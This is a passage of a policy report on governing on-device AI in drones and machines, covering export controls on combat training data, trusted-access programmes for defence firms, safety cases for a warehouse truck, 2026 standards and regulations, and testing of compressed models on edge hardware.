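If chips and models are both hard to control, a government might look for something scarcer to control. Sytsma advises governments to use the time gained from other controls to work on the specific inputs that turn an AI capability into a harm, since these may stay scarce after the models have spread. For an autonomous drone, one such input could be combat data.

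An earlier RAND study proposed something similar in February 2026. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary, *Export Controls on Artificial Intelligence and Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2026), the study recommends that export controls focus on specialised military training data instead of widely available hardware. The United States no longer has a monopoly on the technology, so very strict hardware controls could weaken its own industry and push its partners towards Chinese suppliers. The study also calls for more money and technical expertise for the Bureau of Industry and Security.

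In *RAND's message is bracing*, Pascal published a more detailed summary written by ChatGPT. According to this summary, RAND's data proposal is more tentative, a speculative option for the future, and also covers models trained on the data. The examples are data for flying without satellite navigation, dodging fire and manoeuvring against an enemy. Such data has fewer civilian uses than a chip, and ordinary companies are less likely to sell it.

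The first difficulty in controlling military training data is defining it. Officials would need criteria for what counts, a way to recognise such data, and a way to tell models trained on it from other models. The ability to fly without satellite navigation would be a poor criterion, because a delivery drone among tall buildings may need the same skill. Recordings of drones under fire would be a better one. Even then, military and civilian data can be hard to separate, since CSIS finds that Russia's most successful military AI comes from companies that also serve civilian customers and retrain their models on data from both military and civilian use.

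Proving whose data trained a model is even harder, because developers mix data from many sources and a finished model does not contain a list of its training pictures. An inspector could show a detector a thousand images of air-defence launchers and find that it recognises nearly all of them, but this would not establish whose pictures were used to train it. Distillation would hide the source further, because the student model's developer may never handle the original recordings.

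A data control would also be least effective against countries already at war, such as Russia and Ukraine, which can record their own combat flights every day. It might do more to hinder an army or armed group that has not fought recently and would need someone else's recordings. Even then, it would work only until the data leaked, and it could not stop these groups from collecting ordinary pictures of military vehicles from the internet.

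Interest in controlling data goes beyond drones. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) argues that American firms are selling AI training data to Chinese laboratories and that existing US law could stop them. These sales are a more practical target than a file already in circulation, because each has an identifiable American seller. A rule on combat data would work the same way for defence contractors, but it would have little effect on data that soldiers or volunteers share among themselves.

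### Whether AI companies should help defence firms

Export controls are meant to keep technology from hostile users, but some researchers worry that the American military will not get good American models either. GovAI notes that the leading US companies keep their models' parameters private, so drone developers cannot retrain the models on military data. The models' safeguards also make it harder for developers to get help with code for military drones. The companies put little effort into versions that can run outside a data centre, and they may not want their parameters in a combat zone, where an enemy could steal them. Open-weight models avoid many of these problems, but GovAI considers the best ones to be Chinese.

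GovAI recommends that AI companies consider "trusted access" programmes, in which a company would vet a defence firm and then give it coding tools with fewer guardrails. The firm would use these tools to build its own models for military autonomy. GovAI also recommends that AI companies consider making models for the military that need little computing power. It accepts that there are valid concerns about speeding up the development of autonomous drones, but asks companies to weigh them against the risk that American forces will end up with less reliable models, or with Chinese ones that could have hidden vulnerabilities.

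Other researchers question whether the technology is good enough. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that discussions of autonomous systems and AI weapons have not substantiated claims that AI is fit for military use. The paper predates current models, but GovAI itself found that general-purpose AI cannot yet match human drone operators, which supports the criticism. Steckler (2026), a GovAI researcher, warned in a Carnegie Endowment paper that carelessly handing lethal decisions to autonomous systems could endanger soldiers and make conflict more likely. Steckler wants the Pentagon to invest in testing and keep meaningful human authority over the use of force, which would be compatible with trusted access.

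Better software can make a weapon both safer and more dangerous. If the drone in Zaporizhzhia had navigated better, it might not have killed those three people, but it would have been more likely to reach the gas station.

Tucker (2026), in *Russia is weaponizing US-built AI to make killer drones, cyberattack bots*, reported that Russia was already using American AI to make drones and that AI companies were warning about it. This weakens the argument that refusing to help American defence firms keeps the technology out of the war. It also makes the checks on those firms more important, because an account with fewer guardrails would be useful to a Russian developer who stole it. GovAI advises AI companies to watch closely for adversaries using their coding tools to develop drones.

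Access to coding tools is easier to justify than the sale of a compact model. The coding tool stays on the AI company's servers, so the company can control how it is used. The company can't control the small model that the firm builds with the tool, but that model contains only what the firm was able to put into it. If the AI company instead supplied a compact model, an enemy who captured one drone could obtain the model's parameters and, with them, the benefit of much of the work of shrinking a large model.

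## Safety cases and approval before sale

Product-safety law covers many of the small models that compute thresholds and export rules miss, because it applies to the finished machine and what people use it for. The small YOLOv7 detector needs very little safety evidence in a camera that counts parcels but a great deal in a driverless truck that must stop for people, regardless of the type of chip or the compute used in training.

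Makers of high-risk machines increasingly use this evidence to support a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in its operating domain. The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the maker intends the system to work, such as place, weather, speed and traffic.

### How a maker builds a safety case

The maker first defines the operating domain, the conditions in which the machine is meant to work, because no machine is safe everywhere. It then lists the hazards, or ways the machine could hurt someone under those conditions, including through predictable misuse. For each hazard, the maker sets a tolerable rate of harm, often by comparison with existing machines or human operators, and divides that rate into targets for the parts that could fail, such as the brakes, sensors and model.

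Engineers then collect evidence that each part meets its target and write an argument connecting the evidence to the overall claim. Someone independent of the design team looks for gaps. The maker states its assumptions in this argument, so an outsider can challenge them. Good test results alone would leave many of these assumptions hidden.

### A warehouse truck that must stop for people

Suppose a company makes a driverless pallet truck that detects people with a camera and a small model. The figures are invented to show the reasoning. The operating domain is a lit indoor warehouse with a dry, level floor and adult staff, and the top speed is 1.5 metres a second.

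At 1.5 metres a second, the truck travels 0.45 metres during its reaction time of 0.3 seconds. Braking at 1.5 metres per second squared takes another 0.75 metres, so the truck needs 1.2 metres to stop. If a worker steps out from behind a rack one metre ahead, the truck will hit them even if its detector is perfect. The maker therefore limits the truck to 0.8 metres a second near the ends of racks, where it can stop in about 0.45 metres.

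For the hazard of hitting someone, the maker uses this formula:

serious injuries per hour = encounters per hour × chance of failing to stop × chance that a failure causes serious injury

| Quantity | Maker's figure |
|---|---|
| Tolerable rate of serious injury | 1 in 10 million hours |
| Failures to stop that cause serious injury | 1 in 100, because most people step aside |
| Allowed failures to stop | 1 in 100,000 hours |
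| Part of this for broken hardware | 1 in 1 million hours |
| Encounters with a person in the truck's path | 2 per hour |
| Allowed misses by the detection system | About 1 in 220,000 encounters |

The tolerable rate looks tiny, but 2,000 trucks working 5,000 hours a year each would cause one serious injury a year between them.

The camera model misses one person in 1,000, about 220 times the target rate, so the maker adds a laser scanner that sweeps a plane 15 centimetres above the floor to detect ankles. The scanner misses one person in 100,000. If the two sensors failed independently, both would miss the same person once in 100 million encounters, far better than the target.

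An independent assessor should object to that multiplication. Most of the people the scanner misses are workers who kneel on a low shelf and lean into the aisle with their feet off the floor. The model was trained on few such pictures and misses half of these workers, so the combined rate is one miss in 200,000 encounters, just over the limit. The maker retrains the model until it misses only one in ten of them, which brings the combined rate to one in a million.

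The safety case still fails because a worker leaning out of a shelf may be facing away and cannot easily step aside. Perhaps half of these collisions would cause serious injury, instead of one in 100. That gives 2 × 0.000001 × 0.5, or one serious injury in a million hours, which is ten times the tolerable rate.

The maker changes the operating domain instead of adding a scanner at chest height. The warehouse must now close an aisle to trucks while anyone works on its shelves. If staff follow the rule 95% of the time, the rate falls to one serious injury in 20 million hours. Hardware failures add one in 100 million hours, which brings the total to about 60% of the tolerable rate. But the safety claim now depends on the buyer, because in a warehouse that ignores the rule, the truck is about ten times as dangerous as the maker's target allows.

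### Why older standards struggle with learned models

Functional safety, the older engineering discipline, deals with two kinds of failure. Hardware breaks at random, but engineers can estimate how often, so they add backup parts and self-tests until dangerous failures are rare enough. Software fails because someone specified or wrote it wrongly, so engineers write down what the program must do, trace each requirement to the code that meets it, and test the code's branches.

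A learned model does not fit this method well. Developers train a model because nobody can write a complete rule for what a person looks like in pixels. A reviewer trying to trace the requirement "detect a kneeling worker" to a line of code finds only millions of parameters. Branch testing doesn't help much either, because a typical detector performs the same multiplications on every picture, so one test image exercises practically all of the model's code.

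A system can also kill someone without any part failing. In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, and it did not correctly predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

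Butler, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Computing on the Fly*, summarise the views of 47 experts who met to discuss civilian drones. They warn that neural networks may respect a constraint in training but violate it in a new situation, and that a model may give different outputs for identical inputs. The second problem is less serious for most on-device models, because a fixed model on fixed hardware can usually give repeatable answers. It matters when the maker changes the hardware or compresses the model, as the *ASENA* robot's developers did, because a safety case for the original would not automatically cover the new version.

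### What the newer standards add for road vehicles

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, grades hazards by severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3, where 3 means drivers can rarely prevent the harm). Its lookup table is equivalent to adding the three scores. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, while 9, 8 and 7 give levels C, B and A. At level D, the usual target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one in 100 million hours. That target does not cover cases where a detector's hardware is working but it fails to recognise a pedestrian.

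ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this second kind of danger under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual load on a bicycle, that make a working system behave dangerously. They reduce the risk from known conditions and search for unknown ones. Ford's cruise control had this kind of hazard because it ignored some stopped cars at high speed even though no part was faulty.

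ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies these ideas to AI in vehicles. For example, a requirement to stop for pedestrians becomes a requirement that the training data include children, wheelchair users and people in dark clothing at night. The maker must then argue that the data, training and tests together support the safety claim.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the whole autonomous product and requires a safety case. It lists many hazards and common mistakes, and the maker must address each one or explain why it does not apply. The maker must also choose measurements that would show, after sale, if a claim in the safety case was wrong. The standard does not set a pass mark, so the quality of the result depends heavily on the assessor.

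### What they add for machinery and aircraft

IEC 61508 is the basic standard for industrial equipment. It sets four safety integrity levels. For a function in constant use, level 2 allows at most one dangerous hardware failure per million hours, the same as the hardware figure for the warehouse truck. The 2010 edition mentions AI mainly as a way to correct faults, and advises against it at level 2 and above.

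A technical report from the international standards bodies, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), is more permissive. It sorts AI into three classes: AI that engineers can assess with existing functional-safety methods, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods exist yet. It also distinguishes a model that triggers the safety stop itself from one that engineers have isolated from the safety function. The report gives guidance but sets no requirements, so a maker cannot certify a truck against it. A follow-up series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them.

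Aviation regulators set stricter limits. A failure that would destroy a large airliner must be "extremely improbable", which they take to mean about one in a billion flight hours. Developers use a standard called DO-178C to show that their software meets its requirements. For trained models, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has added "learning assurance", which means evidence about the data, the training process and the finished model, including how the model behaves once converted to run on the aircraft's computer.

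EASA's 2024 guidance covers AI that assists a person or works in a team with one, so it is less useful for a drone that nobody can correct in flight. The standards organisations SAE and EUROCAE have been developing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for models that stop learning before they enter service, as most drone models do.

### The law in December 2026

The table gives the main rules for each kind of machine as of 5 December 2026.

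| Product | Main rule | Status | Who checks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicles, countries in the UN's 1958 agreement | UN regulation on automated driving | Adopted 24 June 2026, expected in force January 2027 | National approval authority |
| Driverless vehicles, United States | Federal vehicle safety standards | In force | Maker |
| Machinery, EU | Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027; a 2006 directive applies until then | Maker, or an outside body for some high-risk products |
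| High-risk AI in machinery, EU | Requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | Due to apply by 2 August 2028 | Outside body |
| Drones flown out of sight, EU | Regulation 2019/947 | In force | Usually the national aviation authority |
| Drones flown out of sight, United States | Waivers and exemptions; proposed Part 108 | Final rule due 7 December 2026 | Federal Aviation Administration |

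### Driverless road vehicles

The UN rules apply to systems that do all the driving, so they don't cover assistance systems such as Ford's BlueCruise. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a maker must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. The maker also needs an audited safety management system, a data recorder in each vehicle and continuous monitoring after sale. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a full safety case supported by simulation, track tests and road tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the rules set no single performance figure that a vehicle must reach.

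UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but an official of the UN working party said January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. January is much more likely because countries have six months to object to a new UN regulation before it enters into force (European Commission, 2025).

The UN forum put the same requirements into two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, which has 62 parties, one country's approval lets the maker sell the vehicle in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which doesn't require countries to accept each other's approvals, and each must write the rules into its own law. American makers currently certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the federal regulator can investigate and require a recall after sale. No federal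 body approves the driving software before sale, although states such as California require permits for driverless cars.

Suppliers have asked for limits on the new duties. In *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, argues that excessive data recording would raise storage costs and complicate vehicle design. It also wants a clear boundary between automated driving and driver assistance. The boundary also affects safety because a maker that calls its system "assistance" can leave the driver responsible for whatever the model misses.

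### Machinery and the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties include risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively.

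Those dates matter less for on-device AI because most of the duties do not apply directly to cars, drones or, since July 2026, machinery, which the Act leaves to their own safety laws. For machinery, the European Commission must copy the relevant AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until machinery standards on AI exist, makers can rely on standards written for the AI Act, but delays to those standards were one reason for the postponement.

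According to Baker McKenzie (2025), most of the Machinery Regulation's rules do not apply until 20 January 2027, some high-risk machines will need an outside assessment, and makers can still assess lower-risk machines themselves. The high-risk list includes safety systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Such a system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time.

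Lawyers can read "self-evolving" in two ways. An article from Cristal Standards (2025) argues that it covers any behaviour a machine has learned, even if the learning ended before sale. A truck maker could reply that a model with fixed parameters does not evolve. The AI Act treats a safety component as high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment for health or safety reasons, so on the maker's reading, a pedestrian detector with fixed parameters could avoid both the outside assessor and the AI requirements due in 2028. The broader reading makes more sense as policy because the maker's would exempt most of the models this law ought to cover, but the wording does not settle which is correct.

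Makers may also dispute whether their model is a safety component. Under the omnibus, AI intended only for automation, convenience or efficiency does not perform a safety function. But the definition of a safety component also includes any part whose failure endangers people. The warehouse truck's maker could hardly argue that its model falls outside this definition, since its safety case relies on the model to detect workers the scanner misses.

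The AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* sets out. The Act's introduction, reproduced by DATUREX, adds that a civilian system falls outside the Act when someone uses it for those purposes. The Act would therefore no longer cover a delivery drone's detector if an army mounted it on an attack drone. National security is hard to separate from public security, according to Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars, so it may be unclear whether the Act covers a police or border drone.

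### Drones flown out of sight

In the EU, an operator that wants to fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight usually applies to the national aviation authority with a risk assessment. The standard method, SORA, scores how many people on the ground the drone could hit and how likely it is to meet other aircraft, then assigns the flight a level from I to VI. At level IV, EASA must verify the drone's design, and at V and VI the drone needs a type certificate, as an airliner does. For some simpler flights over controlled ground, the operator can instead declare that it follows a standard scenario.

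US operators still need a waiver or exemption to fly drones beyond visual line of sight. Part 108, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed in August 2025, would replace this system for drones of up to 1,320 pounds flying below 400 feet (AIN, *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line*, 2026). Operators would need approval for each area where they fly, and larger or more complex operations would need a certificate (Knobbe Martens, *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*). Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet standards the FAA had accepted. Operators would also have to train staff, keep detailed records and take cybersecurity measures (DLA Piper, *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework*, 2025).

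On 3 December, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the White House office that reviews regulations had held the FAA's final rule since 10 July. The legal deadline is 7 December. An executive order had set an earlier deadline, which DLA Piper calculated as 2 April.

One disputed part of the proposal would in some circumstances require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones, except around airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Safety cases would then rely less on the drone's sensors to avoid collisions and more on pilots, who may not be able to see a small drone. The FAA reopened public comment on the issue in January.

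### Where approval fails

Approval works only if someone applies for it, and people who build attack drones from foam and plywood do not. Hobbyists can also fall outside most of the product rules, since the AI Act exempts people who use AI in a purely personal activity. Aviation authorities can still punish a hobbyist for a dangerous flight if they can identify the pilot.

Products that change after sale are a harder problem, because their makers and owners may be cooperative. A warehouse could install a new camera, or a supplier could send a retrained model that is better at recognising kneeling workers but worse at recognising people in wheelchairs. Under the Machinery Regulation, a business that substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties, but somebody first has to decide whether the change is substantial.

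The AI Act uses a similar test for older products. A maker that lawfully sells one unit before the high-risk duties begin can keep selling that type without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. This spares makers from recertifying old products, but it may also give them a reason to leave an old model in place when a safer one exists. Butler and colleagues expect full testing before every release to become impractical for millions of drones with constantly updated models. They recommend approving critical parts separately and monitoring the rest in service, which would require duties that continue after sale.

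Assessors can be weak too. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who wrote it had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe, and they left many hazards unresolved. The independent adviser failed to check their work properly. The Nimrod had no AI, but a truck maker could make the same mistake by citing a million accident-free hours without checking how often anyone leaned out of a shelf in that time.

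Mutual recognition makes weak assessors more harmful, because makers can take their products to the most lenient authority and then sell them in every country that recognises its approval. Few authorities have much experience assessing learned models. They may also lack the staff to check a claim about millions of training images, so they may accept the maker's summary instead.

Passing a test can also be poor evidence of how a machine behaves in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software recognised the test and reduced pollution only while it lasted. A model's test results can also mislead without any deceit, for example when developers have repeatedly adjusted it against the same pictures. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile calls the UN rules a beginning and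 warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

### Self-certification or prior approval

Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the rules and is held responsible if it does not. The maker knows the product best, and it can correct a fault without waiting months for an official to approve the change. Small companies avoid a large fee before their first sale. Self-certification also makes sense while standards are unfinished, since an official without an agreed method may reject good designs or approve bad ones. The threat of recalls and lawsuits gives a solvent company strong reasons to be careful.

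Those reasons are weaker for a company that one bad accident would bankrupt. Prior approval also protects people, such as pedestrians, who never chose to take part in a trial of the product. An outsider is more likely to question an assumption that the design team has made for years, as the warehouse assessor did. Approval can also stop a fault before the maker copies it into thousands of machines.

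In practice the two systems overlap. The FAA certifies airliners before they enter service, but it delegated much of the work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond quickly if a new flight-control function activated by mistake. The function did activate by mistake in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Prior approval does little to ensure safety if the authority cannot check the manufacturer's assumptions itself.

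Prior approval for on-device AI is most justified where a mistake could kill a bystander and the maker could not quickly replace the model. Driverless cars and heavy delivery drones over towns meet the first condition, and a machine with no data link meets the second. Self-certification is probably enough for a slow inspection robot behind a fence, which meets neither. The warehouse truck is in between, so an outside assessor should at least check the part of the system that detects people, while the maker can certify the battery and route planner.

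An authority must also be willing to refuse approval. Miller and Lohn conclude in a brief for CSET that onboard AI may be inappropriate in some high-risk settings, or may need extra safeguards. If the warehouse truck's detector could not meet its target on a cheap chip, the maker would have to buy a better chip, slow the truck down or keep people out of its way.

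## Testing the finished model on the finished device

The safety case for the warehouse truck used a camera model that missed one person in 1,000. That figure applies to the truck only if the maker measured it with the compressed model, on the truck's computer, using pictures from the truck's camera. Developers usually train and first test a model on a much more powerful machine, and much changes before it reaches the product.

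### How the product differs from the original model

After quantization, software often called a compiler rewrites the model's calculations for the device's chip. It may merge several steps into one or replace a step that the chip cannot perform.

Two chips can get different results from the same parameters and steps because of rounding. One common 16-bit format cannot represent odd numbers between 2,048 and 4,096, so adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, and adding another 1 still gives 2,048. A chip that adds the two ones first gets 2,050. A model performs millions of additions, and different chips do them in different orders. The effect is usually tiny, but it can change the answer when the model's top two choices have nearly equal scores.

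A chip slows itself down when it gets too hot, and Butler and colleagues warn that this can make a drone's response times irregular when its flight is least stable. They add that AI software rarely comes with a guaranteed maximum running time. The truck's stopping distance of 1.2 metres was based on an assumed reaction time of 0.3 seconds. If a hot chip raised that to 0.5 seconds, the truck would need 1.5 metres to stop, even though its detector was just as accurate. A model that fits on the board by itself may also slow down or fail when the navigation software needs the same memory.

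The camera also affects how well the model performs. Public test pictures are mostly sharp and well lit, while a cheap sensor produces grainy pictures in a dim aisle and its lens collects dust.

### What happened when researchers moved models to a robotics board

A November 2026 study, *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, measured some of these changes. UAVBench is a set of 2,000 multiple-choice questions about drone missions. In one question, a drone is searching an area near an airport. Satellite positioning is poor, the crosswind grows stronger with altitude, and the battery reserve is 30%. The model must choose the best of seven actions. A model that always answered C would score 25.3% on the full set.

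The researchers began on a Mac, comparing ordinary language models, which write out an answer, with structured decision models, which return a probability for each option. The best decision model, H2O Lightning 4B, scored 77.65%, and the best small language model scored 70.20%. UAVBench reports 83.55% for a hosted model with 235 billion parameters.

Quantization harmed some models far more than others. Going from 16 bits to 4 lowered LFM2 2.6B's score by only 1.25 percentage points, but it lowered Qwen2.5 3B's by 8.2 points and SmolLM2 1.7B's by 20. One conversion of Google's Gemma model failed completely, with its calculations producing invalid numbers. The researchers caught this by inspecting the raw outputs. From a score alone, they could have mistaken the broken conversion for a weak model.

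They then ran the same model files and questions on a Qualcomm RB3 Gen 2, a development board for robots. H2O was so slow on the board that they tested it on only 100 questions.

| Model | Correct on Mac | Correct on board | Answers that changed | Typical time on Mac | Typical time on board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.10% | 41.05% | 56 of 1,999 | 0.3 s | 4.0 s |
| LFM2 2.6B | 69.30% | 68.30% | 224 of 1,999 | 0.5 s | 6.3 s |
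| H2O Lightning 4B | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 1.0 s | 16.8 s |

Accuracy barely changed between the Mac and the board, but LFM2 gave different answers to about one question in nine. The Mac was right and the board wrong on 79 questions, and the reverse was true on 59. Chance could explain that difference, but the results are also compatible with a true accuracy loss of about two percentage points on the board.

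The researchers reran 20 of the questions with changed answers per model, three times on each machine. The two machines disagreed every time, so the changes were not random. A developer could therefore repeat a test on the Mac indefinitely without finding the board's mistakes.

The models ran about 12 to 17 times slower on the board. H2O typically took 16.8 seconds to answer, in which time a drone flying at 15 metres a second would cover about 250 metres.

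H2O's 77.65% also came from the Mac rather than the board, and from an 8-bit version of the model, while the comparison between the two machines used a 4-bit version. On 32 of the 100 questions, at least one of H2O's probabilities also differed by more than 0.01 between the machines, and the largest difference was 0.17. A drone programmed to act only when the model gives an option a probability of at least 50% could act when the model runs on one machine but wait when it runs on the other.

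The other three decision models never answered a question on the board. GLiDE 0.4B passed its checks on the Mac, but the board's software could not prepare it for the graphics processor. GLiDE 0.8B used a mathematical operation that the conversion software did not support. Liquid d1 chose the same answers after conversion on ten trial questions, but its probabilities shifted by up to 0.002, twice the limit the researchers had set in advance, so they did not run it on the board. Even with H2O, the researchers had to leave one block of parameters on the main processor because it was almost twice as large as the board's graphics software would accept in one piece.

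These failures concern one board and its software, and another conversion method might have worked. Liquid d1 failed a strict rule but may still have been usable. UAVBench is a written test that gives the model the drone's altitude and battery level, which a real drone would have to get from its sensors. Still, the study is good evidence that testing on a convenient computer can identify a promising model without predicting its individual answers or speed on the device.

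### Accuracy on rare and unusual inputs

An average score can also hide the inputs on which compression does the most damage. In *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025) compressed five sizes of YOLO12, a later relative of the small YOLOv7 detector. They used a fast 8-bit method that rounds the model's intermediate results as well as its parameters. On clear pictures, compression lowered the smallest model's mean average precision from 40.5% to 33.3% and the largest model's from 55.1% to 52.0%.

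The researchers then added light noise, like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light. The smallest model's score dropped to about 31% uncompressed and about 23% compressed, but blur reduced both versions' scores by the same proportion. Including noisy and blurred pictures when setting up the compression mostly didn't help, except with the largest model. All the tests ran on a desktop graphics card, so the scores could change further on a drone's board.

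Four-bit compression can reduce a model's accuracy much more on unusual pictures than on ordinary ones. *Recti-Q* (Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin, 2026) tested an image classifier that lost only 0.9 percentage points on ordinary pictures but 5.6 on pictures with very low contrast, the largest loss reported in the paper. Another model, ResNet50, lost almost nothing, but its file had hardly shrunk, so this is poor evidence that it withstands compression.

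Compressing a model can also make it worse at recognizing rare conditions while barely changing its overall accuracy. The plant-health model in *CropCop* (2026) lost 0.05 points of overall accuracy after quantization, but for conditions with fewer than 100 training pictures, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms fell by an average of 2.56 points. Some of these conditions had as few as seven test pictures, so the size of the loss is uncertain. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and Saqib (2026) found that pruning medical-image models generally harmed recognition of rare conditions earlier and more severely than that of common ones.

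But compression does not always reduce accuracy most on unusual cases. *CrowdCC* (2026) tested 26 models that count people in crowds, and the 8-bit versions mostly handled haze, blur and noise about as well as the originals. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026), compressed language models often kept a larger share of their accuracy on obscure facts than on well-known ones. A maker therefore cannot rely on good results from someone else's model. The truck's maker needs to test its own compressed detector on several hundred pictures of kneeling workers, including some in poor light.

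### How many clean trials a claim needs

If a machine fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers commonly ask for 95% confidence, which means ruling out any failure rate that would give such a clean run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n to 0.05 gives:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is very close to −3 and, for a small failure rate p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. A maker that wants to show a failure rate below one in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the maker needs about 47,000 in total.

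The trials must be independent and resemble real use. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 30,000 in under 17 minutes, but consecutive pictures are nearly identical. If the detector recognises a worker in one, it will probably recognise the same worker in the next. Seventeen minutes of pictures from one aisle might show only a few dozen separate encounters.

In the warehouse truck's safety case, the maker put the chance that both sensors would miss the same person at one in a million. Showing this directly would take 3 million encounters in which at least one sensor detected the person. At two encounters an hour and 5,000 working hours a year, 300 trucks would need a year. The maker can test each sensor separately with far fewer encounters, but it must then show how often both miss the same person, which its first calculation got wrong.

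### Road deaths and robotaxi mileage

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. When the report came out, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

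Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports driving over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about as far as the first calculation required. It drove roughly 100 million of those miles in the first half of 2026. Even at that pace, 8.8 billion miles would take more than 40 years.

Reaching 270 million miles does not settle whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths, because the 275 million miles must contain no deaths and Waymo's record includes fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. Waymo's comparisons count crashes regardless of who caused them. The figure of 1.09 also covers all American roads, while Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on city streets. At 171 million miles, Waymo said it had too few miles to test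 fatal crashes separately.

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so the evidence on them is much stronger. Waymo's figures for those 171 million miles work out to about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 38 expected for human drivers. By June 2026, the company reported a 95% reduction in such crashes and an 82% reduction in crashes with any injury. Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports it must file with the federal regulator, and it publishes the data. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

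Together these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do in the same places. They provide little evidence about other companies' cars, or about Waymo's own in heavy snow, which is rare in the cities the data covers.

### Small fleets and frequent updates

A small drone maker cannot collect evidence on this scale. Suppose it has 50 drones that each fly 600 hours a year, or 30,000 hours in total. After a year without an injury, the maker can claim that its drones cause fewer than one injury per 10,000 hours. To claim fewer than one per million hours, it would need another 99 years of flying without an injury.

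Updates make this worse because, strictly speaking, injury-free hours are evidence only about the software version that flew them. If the maker installs a new model every month, each version flies only 2,500 hours. That is enough to show a rate below one injury in about 830 hours.

Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software versions because splitting them up would weaken the statistics. This is reasonable for measuring whether the service as a whole has reduced injuries. But a worse version released last month would hardly affect the total, so Waymo relies on a separate safety review before each release.

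Earlier evidence is still partly useful after an update if the maker can show what the update didn't change. A new route planner, for instance, doesn't change the detector's ability to recognise people, but it may send the drone to places where they are harder to see. For a new detector, the maker can run thousands of stored recordings through the old and new versions on the same board and examine every answer that changed. This inexpensive test may reveal a dangerous change that the average score hides.

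The size of an update is a poor guide to how much retesting it needs. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues developed small patches that a manufacturer could send to robots already in use. One patch was less than 1% of its model's size but raised accuracy on pictures with one kind of noise from 20% to 27%. A bad patch of the same size could presumably do as much harm.

### Simulation and how to check it

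Makers use simulation because they can run a million dangerous encounters without hurting anyone. For an on-device model, the best arrangement connects the real board to simulated cameras and sensors, which engineers call hardware-in-the-loop testing. The test then includes the effects of quantization, slow responses and heat, which a simulation run entirely on a desktop computer leaves out.

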